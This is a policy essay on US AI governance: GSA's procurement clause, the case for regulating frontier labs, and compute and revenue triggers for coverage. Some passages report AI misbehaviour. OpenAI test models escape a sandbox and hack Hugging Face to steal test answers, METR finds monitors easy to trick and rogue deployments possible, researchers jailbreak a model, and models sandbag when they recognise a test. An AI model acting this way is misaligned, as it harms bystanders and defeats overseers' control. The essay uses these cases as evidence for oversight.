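The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of vendors, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that integrators, companies that only install other firms' models, "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The same objection would apply to a clause asking integrators to guarantee that a model will never help anyone make a weapon.

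Most of the language about the principles disappeared in October. But the order still binds agencies, and contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles if an agency asks. The government also kept its right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who did not know exactly what that phrase means and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they dislike.

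Truthfulness affects safety somewhat, because a confident wrong answer about a drug dose can hurt someone. But the principles don't cover whether a model could help with a biological attack or escape its developer's control. The closest thing to a frontier safety duty in the clause is the seven-day notice, which requires a contractor to tell the agency about a material change that significantly weakens a model's guardrails. The agency can then stop using the model, but it can't stop the lab from making the change or selling the changed model to others.

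Disclosure has similar limits. The June text also required vendors to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). This notice would give an agency time to repeat its own tests and would tell it a good deal about the systems it uses, but very little about what the lab is training next.

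### When a safeguard gets in the buyer's way

From a safety point of view, the strangest part of the March draft was its limit on refusals. Under its terms, the government would have had a license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies. The vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, so the ban was aimed mainly at the filters, instructions and usage rules that a company puts around a model.

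Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the clause as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The government's reason is understandable, since a buyer has to be able to rely on what it buys. A public health laboratory may need to ask detailed questions about a dangerous virus, and a prosecutor may need a summary of violent evidence. If a commercial filter blocks these requests, the agency can't use the tool for the work it bought it to do, and it may not discover this until an emergency.

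Commercial filters can be too cautious. Tillipman asked ChatGPT whether a needle or a device was better for piercing a child's ears, and it refused to answer, probably because the question mentioned both needles and children.

EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) objects that a company would have to disable any guardrail that interfered with a government request. EFF also worries about surveillance, because the government interprets the law loosely when deciding what information it may collect. Limiting the government only to what is "lawful" gives little protection if the agency that wants the data also interprets the law.

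Tillipman makes the more technical objection that the draft didn't distinguish between two kinds of blocked questions. Vendors block some questions because the topic could embarrass them, and removing those blocks doesn't make the answers worse. They block others because the model is unreliable on the subject. If a vendor removes a block on legal advice, the model may give a confident but wrong answer, and the vendor may then break the clause's separate promise of truthful output. The draft also didn't specify who would pay if an agency relied on the wrong answer.

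This seems right, and the draft could have addressed it by letting a vendor keep a block if test results justified it. The danger to the general public was smaller than the critics' language suggests, since a lab could have removed the filters for agencies alone. But an agency's version could still do damage, because a model without filters would be easier to misuse if a criminal stole an employee's password or hid instructions in a document the model reads. A clause that requires vendors to give notice of weaker guardrails while banning some guardrails is also hard to follow.

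Baker Botts, another law firm, adds that the European Union requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in safeguards against harmful output, and the draft might have treated those safeguards as discretionary policies. A lab could therefore have had difficulty selling the same system in both markets. A separate version for the American government would solve much of that problem but require more testing.

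In June GSA narrowed the license to the work described in each contract. Lawyers disagree about whether it kept the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues write that GSA removed the ban, but Letson and colleagues list it among the terms that stayed largely the same. Will's report on the October text doesn't mention a ban. The final clause takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, so a filter could still cause trouble if it blocks something the contract requires.

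The government removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, as Baker Botts notes. But on October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its agreement with the company (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Agencies get 40 percent off the usual price for Claude when they pay by the amount of text processed. Anthropic was evidently willing to work with GSA even though it had refused the Pentagon's demand. The deal doesn't prove that Anthropic is happy with every term, since contracting officers can choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts.

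National security agencies work under different instructions. Tillipman recounts that the Pentagon, in its January 2026 AI strategy, called for models "free from usage policy constraints" and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". A national security presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, followed in June. Like the order on "woke AI", it changes a lab's duties only when an agency writes the memorandum's instructions into a contract. The milder GSA clause therefore doesn't show what a lab must accept to sell to the military.

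### The same route for safety terms

A different administration could use GSA's method to require safety measures without a vote in Congress. GSA (2026), a memo on the overhaul of its purchasing regulation, allows deviations to add language that an executive order or a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires. A president could order agencies to buy only from labs that test whether their models could assist with biological weapons. OMB would then specify the tests, and GSA would add them to its clause.

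This might not be quick. GSA's clause took effect nearly fifteen months after Trump signed the order on "woke AI", following two drafts and a public hearing. Several states could pass a frontier law in that time. A second attempt might go faster because the clause already exists and vendors know how it works.

The October clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for "safety" and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend use of the model at any time. Officials could count hacking skill among these factors without changing the clause. The results would help an agency choose between models, but they would cover only models offered to the government, probably after the public already had them.

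The same vagueness worries people who don't trust the current administration. *‘Hallelujah’* also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks the October text is much better than the drafts but that officials could still read "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly to advance a political agenda. Safety terms would carry a similar risk. An official could fail a model on an undisclosed safety test because the company had criticized the president. Tillipman proposes setting criteria in advance and giving the vendor a chance to fix problems, which would also make safety tests more credible.

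Vendors might challenge the use of procurement rules to impose such terms. Palantir argued in its comments on the June text that GSA has no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Other companies warned that they might sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts. Baker Botts points out that the most aggressive terms in the March draft rested on the general law about economical purchasing, without specific permission from Congress. These objections would apply equally to a clause about ideology and one about biological weapons, so a company that defeated the neutrality terms in court on such grounds could make it harder for a later president to impose safety terms.

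One procedural objection, that GSA gave too little public notice, has become weaker. A purchasing policy with significant effects outside the agency normally can't take effect until 60 days after the government publishes it for comment. In March, GSA at first allowed only 14 days for comments, on its own website. It extended the period to 28 days after criticism from industry, and then published the June draft in the official record. The notice accompanying that draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), explains that GSA wanted feedback before choosing between a deviation and formal rulemaking. The clause took effect four months after the draft's publication.

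GSA chose the deviation first, so it can withdraw the clause without the full process for changing a regulation. It also plans a formal rulemaking, and a finished rule would take longer to undo. A statute would last longest. Withdrawing the clause would not automatically cancel the terms in contracts companies had already signed, but officials could modify those contracts or stop enforcing the terms.

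The affirmative action order shows that a purchasing condition can last for decades and still end suddenly. President Johnson signed it in 1965, and presidents of both parties kept it for 59 years, until Trump revoked it on his second day back in office in January 2025. Miller's results suggest that some of the changes the order caused at companies could outlast it. Lasting changes are less likely at AI labs, because control of the White House may change before a lab has recovered the cost of a new safety program. A lab that expects the next president to drop a requirement has good reason to meet it as cheaply as possible, perhaps with a separate version for the government that it can abandon later.

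## The case for regulating the leading developers

A law aimed at the leading developers would bind a lab whether or not it wanted federal business, and it could cover models the lab never sells. A contract clause applies to a lab, or to its unsold models, only if the lab agrees to it. These advantages matter only if the most serious dangers come from a few companies, which supporters of such a law have to show.

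Supporters argue that new dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models, and that some can do harm during training or internal use, before a model has any customers. Only a few companies build these models, they say, so a small staff of regulators could watch them closely, and the companies can afford to comply. They add that early rules would give the government and the public information that they now get only when a lab chooses to share it. The argument also depends on the premise that labs won't do enough voluntarily, which supporters don't always state.

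The events of 2026 give good support to the claims about internal use and information, but much less to the idea that regulators could keep up.

### Why the company and not the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan made this case most fully in 2025. They compare regulating how people use AI, regulating the models, and regulating the companies that build them.

One example of regulating the uses of AI is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement. A law like this covers a vast number of ordinary businesses but does little about flaws that arise in training, which those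 businesses have no means of finding.

A law about models has to define when a model is new. Labs fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. If every small change makes a new model, a lab has to file reports constantly, and if only a large training run does, the lab can make a dangerous improvement without reporting anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that each covered company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running, and that it report major decisions in between. The law would then not need to define when a model is new.

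Some dangers come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a lab that has a very capable agent with no knowledge of how to create biological threats, and a weaker model that has some of that knowledge. The two together could be much more dangerous than either alone. Other failures don't involve a model, such as a foreign government stealing a training secret or a disloyal employee sabotaging the lab's internal safety systems. A rule about the properties of models would address neither.

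Drug regulators can approve products one at a time because drugs take years to develop and almost nothing a company does after shipping a pill can make it riskier. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so American law regulates many financial companies as institutions, with duties that depend partly on their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI labs resemble banks, because labs keep changing their models after release and have to defend them against new attacks.

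The comparison works better for a model that a lab runs on its own servers than for an open-weight model, which is more like the pill because nothing the developer does later affects the copies. Bank examiners also have established measures of trouble, such as unpaid loans and thin capital, while researchers still disagree about how to measure the risks of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and argue that the first job of regulation is to reduce the uncertainty. They also warn against a law that applies only once a model has displayed dangerous properties, since it would give labs a reason not to look for them. A law that covers labs based on their spending avoids this problem, because it applies whether or not they find such properties.

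### Where new capabilities appear

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that society is least prepared for the newest AI capabilities, and that these are most likely to appear at the frontier labs. Watching those labs also lets governments see capabilities before they spread. Ball estimates that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so many other people, including criminals, can soon afford what one lab has today.

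In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The card reported a "striking leap" over the company's previous best model on many benchmarks. Because of that increase, Anthropic did not make the model generally available and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the card, Anthropic had been using an early version internally since February 24, more than a month before the public learned of the model.

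This supports the claim that dangerous capabilities appear first at a leading lab. A purchasing rule would have applied to almost nothing, because Anthropic made its decision before putting the model on general sale, and the Pentagon had moved to exclude the company a month earlier.

The Mythos Preview case also helps the other side, because a lab held back its best product when neither federal law nor its own safety policy required it to. Supporters of regulating the labs can answer that another lab might have released the model, and that no federal safety statute would have prevented it. That is true, but it makes the case evidence about where danger appears rather than about how badly labs behave.

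The period of caution was also short. By June, Anthropic had released a successor in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners.

Less capable models can share some of a leading model's dangerous capabilities. Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic found in its own tests that less capable models could do the same, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. The claim about the frontier therefore holds when a capability first appears, but weakens as other developers catch up.

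### Before there is a customer

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access, and reduced the models' usual refusals to see their full ability. OpenAI (2026) describes what followed.

The models could install software packages only through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers and took the answers from its database. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed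 more than 17,000 recorded events, and that it did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The attack is the strongest single piece of evidence that internal use can cause serious harm, because the victim was a bystander and one of the models wasn't a product.

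OpenAI was a Pentagon contractor at the time, but a contract clause about the systems a company delivers would not have covered the prototype. A contract condition on the lab's whole safety program might have covered it, if OpenAI had agreed to one. A law that only required government approval before release would not have covered it either. To prevent an incident like this, a regulator needs some say over how a lab conducts its own tests.

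California's frontier law already applied to large developers, but it didn't prevent the break-in. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would apply minimum standards to internal use as well as public release. But a government examiner probably wouldn't have found an unknown flaw that OpenAI's own security staff had missed. Requiring developers to monitor such tests closely, and to stop them when a model leaves the sandbox, seems more realistic.

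The incident was unusual because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards. But a broader study by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, found problems at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, such as getting more computing power. A tester working inside Anthropic found that some monitoring systems were trivial to trick and that some cloud jobs ran outside them. The tester also found the models "comically bad" at important parts of the process, which is reassuring for now, but future models may be more competent.

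### AI that speeds up AI research

The other worry about internal use is that a lab's models help build their successors faster than outsiders can follow. METR spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. It reported in November that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI (summarized in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

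The estimate is highly uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

Even so, a doubling of AI progress would require a larger speedup in the lab's own research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used in training and the quality of the training methods. Suppose each normally adds one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still adds one, better methods must add three, so researchers have to improve their methods three times as fast.

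Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the rate of improvement rises with the square root of each:

rate of improvement = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra starts with a rate two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much work, then guesses that the multiple is about ten today because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this investigation. The model is too simple to support a precise number, but it shows how a lab's internal work could change enormously while its public releases seemed to improve only somewhat faster.

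Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In early November, Anthropic said in a share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

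METR's findings support the claim that important risks can grow before customers see anything. Ordinary purchasing rules would not have revealed them, because they concern how a lab builds its next model.

### What outsiders get to know

METR's investigation depended on Anthropic's permission, and the company had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since Ball and Ramakrishnan want labs to guard secrets of this kind. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's main conclusion largely on trust.

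An earlier episode is more troubling. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below double. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but added that more than double seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because a survey about the use of the company's models provided little evidence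 about the overall risk.

Outsiders know about Anthropic's faults partly because it was more open than its competitors and let investigators in. This is a good argument for making disclosure a legal duty. If disclosure is voluntary, the most open lab attracts the most criticism, and the others can avoid it by sharing nothing.

ARI's blueprint describes a possible duty for each covered developer to report auditable figures on automated research every three months, such as the share of computing power it devotes to autonomous work and the share of results that a human examines. Developers would also have to report major changes within four business days and would face penalties for knowingly false statements.

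However, most of this would go to the government in confidence. The public would get an annual report combining the companies' figures, plus summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. The premise about information is therefore strong for regulators but weaker for everyone else. Congress could also obtain some of the evidence without a new law. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But a single subpoena would cover one company at one point in time, and the research is changing by the month.

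### A few firms and a small staff

A regulator of frontier developers would have few companies to watch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, which is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's count of five to ten American firms at the frontier. ARI's blueprint covers five areas of risk: biological, nuclear and other weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Examining ten companies once in each area would take 50 examinations per cycle. By comparison, federal agencies signed more than 1,700 new AI contracts in about two and a half years.

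Fifty examinations could still be too many for a government with too few experts. ARI wants a standing team to examine each developer's safety practices, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. It would have the government do all the examining at first because no healthy market of independent auditors exists, and it recognizes that this requires dedicated funding and hiring powers. It also expects the workload to become a problem as developers, models and risks multiply.

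The executive branch's recent record on AI oversight is not encouraging. The June order on voluntary testing gave officials until August 1 to develop a process for deciding which models the program covers, but Spencer Fane notes that the deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework. Agencies have also struggled to find data scientists to evaluate ordinary AI purchases. Close supervision is possible in principle because there are so few firms, but Congress would have to fund staff who can do it.

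The cost to the companies is easier to defend. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a faster annual rate in the part of 2026 that the estimate covers. If a safety program with outside examinations cost $100 million a year, that would be about 0.12 percent of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate in November.

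Delays would cost a lab more than examiners would. At that run rate, monthly revenue is about $6.75 billion, so if waiting for approval of a new model cut one month's sales by 5 percent, the lab would lose about $340 million. It could survive that loss, but it would fight a rule that often caused such delays.

Supervision might also save the labs some money. Ball points out that they could avoid duplicating research by sharing what they learn about jailbreaks and other safety problems, but that sharing it directly risks breaking antitrust law. A government office or an approved private body could pass the information between them.

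### Promises the labs have changed

Much of this regulation would be unnecessary if the labs voluntarily kept strict safety promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that in the past two years the three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have each "walked back or worked around" their own safety commitments, and that no external standard stopped them.

The group is campaigning for federal rules, so its summary needs support from another source. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about the largest companies. The institute gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Like the group, the institute works to reduce the dangers of AI, so the two judgments are not fully independent.

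Anthropic's change to its safety policy is easy to verify because the company announced it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. The company replaced that policy on February 24, 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released one. Anthropic said that the overall risk depends on every frontier developer, so a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

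A safety promise gives the public little protection if the lab can rewrite it when it becomes expensive. Some changes are reasonable, since a company may learn that an old rule was useless, but companies also face pressure from investors. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the argument that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns, even at a company founded with safety as its purpose.

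This evidence supports the unstated premise that voluntary action isn't enough. A purchasing rule could have helped a little by letting an agency write a lab's published policy into a contract. The lab would then have needed the agency's consent to weaken the policy for that contract, but it could still have changed the policy for everyone else or let the contract end.

### Slowing the most careful labs

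Critics object that rules might hold back the labs that take safety most seriously, while reckless ones go ahead. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped its pause commitment, warning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in PC Gamer).

The risk of losing ground to rivals is a reasonable argument against one lab acting alone, but it also supports a common rule. If all the leading labs have to meet the same standard, a careful lab loses less by meeting it, and probably loses less than its rivals because it already runs many of the tests. The case for a common rule fails to the extent that the law doesn't reach serious competitors, whether foreign or just below the law's threshold.

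A badly designed rule could still put careful labs at a disadvantage, because a lab that searches hard for dangerous behavior will find more of it and have more to report. ARI's blueprint would bar the government from penalizing a developer solely for a truthful disclosure, but newspapers and customers could still treat the longest report as a sign of the most dangerous lab.

### Protecting incumbents

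Regulation often favors large companies because they can spread its fixed costs over more sales. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, which will also make some people suspicious. A company may want rules because it believes in them, or because it expects them to burden a competitor more than itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high threshold exempts small firms. In their example, the law covers a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. A university laboratory or a start-up with twenty employees would have no duties under it.

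The objection is stronger for challengers that have just become big enough to qualify. A fixed compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.02 percent of Anthropic's run rate. A challenger might hold its spending below the threshold to avoid the duties. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by phasing the duties in, but that would weaken supervision of a company that may already have a very capable model.

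### Capture by the regulated

A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the companies it is meant to supervise. Having only a handful of companies makes supervision practical, but it also makes capture more likely, because officials deal with the same people every week, rely on them for technical knowledge, and may hope to work for them later at a much higher salary.

ARI's blueprint includes safeguards against this. Private auditors might eventually help the government, but developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from one lab. Auditors and government teams would rotate and face limits on taking jobs at the companies they examine. The government would do some of the examinations itself to keep enough expertise to check the auditors' work.

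Ball shares the worry about central regulators but draws the opposite conclusion. Under Ball's proposal, government would license several competing private bodies, and labs could choose whether to join one. A lab that met its body's standards would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation) when a customer misused its model. Competition might produce better methods than a single agency could, but labs would also have a reason to pick the most lenient body. Ball proposes safeguards to keep the bodies from competing by lowering their standards. ARI would give neither labs nor their models any immunity for passing an examination. Its approach seems safer for the gravest risks, because the lab that opts out of a voluntary scheme like Ball's might be the one that most needs watching.

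Officials can also abuse a regulator's power for political ends. A federal judge found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order to halt a lab's work would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. That procedure would give a lab more protection than it has against informal pressure from officials.

### Falling behind China

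The last objection is that American rules would slow American labs while Chinese ones carry on. The United States could lose a military and economic advantage because of the delay, and customers who could not get an American model might download a Chinese one.

Five Democratic senators raised the second concern in a letter to the administration on August 3. Spencer Fane reports that they warned that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models increased the incentive to adopt open-weight models from China, and that they wrote that the government "cannot be passive" as these capabilities emerge. A statute with published standards would answer much of their complaint about sudden restrictions without clear criteria.

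Some legal duties on leading AI labs would help the United States keep its lead over China. A foreign competitor that steals a training secret gets years of expensive research for almost nothing, so a law that makes labs guard their secrets slows China more than it slows the labs. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not settle how large the American lead is or which rules would erode or protect it.

The objection about falling behind applies most strongly to limits on internal research. If a lab has to wait 30 days before selling a model, it loses revenue but can keep using the model to develop the next one. If it has to stop using the model internally for 30 days, and METR's estimate is right, it loses about as much progress as it used to make in 60 days. Duties to report and to protect secrets take much less time, so the objection gives lawmakers little reason to reject them. A power to halt internal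 work would address the greatest danger that supporters describe, but it would also set a lab back the most in a race.

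## How a law can pick out the leading developers

A law that applies only to leading developers needs a *trigger*, the test that decides which firms or models it covers. Triggers usually measure the computing power used to train a model or the revenue of the company that trained it, and California, New York and Illinois combine the two. Combining them keeps the number of companies with heavy duties very small. But a well-funded lab with no revenue gets only light duties, and a small firm with a strong model copied from a larger one may get none.

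### Training compute

Training compute stands in for capability, because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. A lab can also predict its total before training starts, because it has to reserve chips months ahead. The European Union relies on this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting its threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. New York's amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), likewise covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to pass the law's threshold.

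A lab can work out the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of that speed they actually achieved. It can also use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word. Suppose a lab trains a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold of 10^26. If the lab then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model.

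An inspector could compare these figures with chip purchases and cloud bills. Outsiders usually have neither, so they estimate from what the lab publishes. The lab in the example could stay below the threshold by doing less than half of its planned reinforcement learning. A leading lab probably wouldn't accept a weaker model to avoid paperwork, but a company further behind might.

The American laws are less clear when one firm modifies another's model. They count the compute used for the original training run plus any changes the developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". Read literally, this could make a start-up a frontier developer if it uses a little compute to adjust a published model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a firm that modifies another's model as a provider only if its changes use more than a third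 of the original compute.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time, for two reasons. First, more models pass it as chips improve and budgets grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's 2023 figure within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Second, better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. The threshold would then cover many unremarkable models and miss efficient ones that are just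 as capable as those it covers.

### What a compute count misses

The count excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. A customer who has a model attempt each problem a hundred times and keeps the best answer can get much better results than one who has the same model try once, although the legal count is the same for both. A developer near the threshold could therefore spend money on longer reasoning at run time instead of a larger training run.

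The American laws count the computation used in reinforcement learning, but they don't specify how to count it. Much of it goes into the model's repeated attempts at a task, which closely resemble ordinary use of the model. The natural reading is that all of it counts, but a lab could argue that these attempts don't.

Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of ability for little compute. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, started from a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training that earlier model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3 percent of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The reinforcement learning took only a fraction as many. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

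Developers can also use *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, to give it similar abilities far more cheaply. An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The amended law's definition omits this clause.

The clause would mainly have stopped large labs from treating small versions of their own models as unregulated products. It would not have covered a small firm that distilled someone else's model, because the early version put its duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

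### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance and, more loosely, for how widely people use its products. Accountants already calculate it, and auditors and tax officials can check it. But the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab that passes $500 million in March 2026 doesn't take on the heavier duties until January 2027. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months, which suggests how much a lab can grow during that delay.

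The laws add together the revenue of companies under common control, so a company can't avoid a revenue threshold just by splitting in two. But a lab that doesn't sell anything falls below the threshold anyway. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months without a product. New York's law originally defined a large developer by its compute, which is better suited to covering such a company. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue threshold.

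Research spending measures how hard a company is trying to build advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year would cover a rich lab even if it had no sales. The threshold should also continue to identify the leaders fairly well, because they keep raising their budgets. It would do worse at finding a firm that reaches last year's abilities on a much smaller budget.

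AI development spending is harder to measure than revenue, because company accounts don't normally separate AI research from other engineering. A firm could label research as product development or get free computing from an investor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July, is meant to prevent some of this. It counts training, modification, security and evaluation as AI development spending, however the company treats the money in its accounts or tax returns.

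The bill measures a company's total spending over the previous 36 months, recalculated monthly. Its middle tier starts at $1 billion over that whole period, so a company spending a steady $400 million a year would reach it after 30 months. This threshold is much lower than Ball and Ramakrishnan's. But the company must also have had more than $50 million in revenue over the same period, so a lab with no sales could spend billions and stay in the lowest tier. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin praises the spending test for sparing start-ups. The test would spare most of them even without the revenue condition, since few start-ups spend $1 billion.

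### Users and measured capability

The number of users is a proxy for how many people a faulty product could affect. California's law on labeling AI-generated images, audio and video applies to companies with more than a million monthly users. The EU's AI Act lists a model's reach among the grounds for stricter rules, and presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the European market.

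Officials can ask companies for usage figures, but one person may have several accounts, and a single reseller contract may cover thousands of customers. Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model once people have copied it. As AI spreads, a fixed user threshold will also cover more ordinary products. The biggest drawback for catastrophic risk is that a model has no outside users during training and internal testing. Even after release, a single user could cause a catastrophe if the model can help build a biological weapon.

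Measured capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about. The developer, an outside tester or a government office could check whether a model can find serious software flaws or guide an amateur through making a pathogen. These tests work best after most of the training is over, so a law that relied on them alone would do little to regulate a lab's security before then. Testers can also miss an ability that someone discovers months later with a better technique.

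A lab could avoid crossing a capability threshold by not testing very hard for dangerous capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, and a model that recognizes a test may perform worse on purpose. Tests also go out of date quickly, because models start answering nearly every question correctly or the questions end up in their training data. But a model that can help make a pathogen is no safer once ten other companies have one like it, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover companies well behind the leaders.

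The EU combines compute with a judgment about capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, a developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present such a risk, and the Commission can designate other models. Officials can therefore correct errors in both directions, but they need enough expertise to rebut the developer's arguments.

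### The rules in December 2026

The table compares the main laws and proposals. A *safety framework* is a company's published plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Largest ordinary penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
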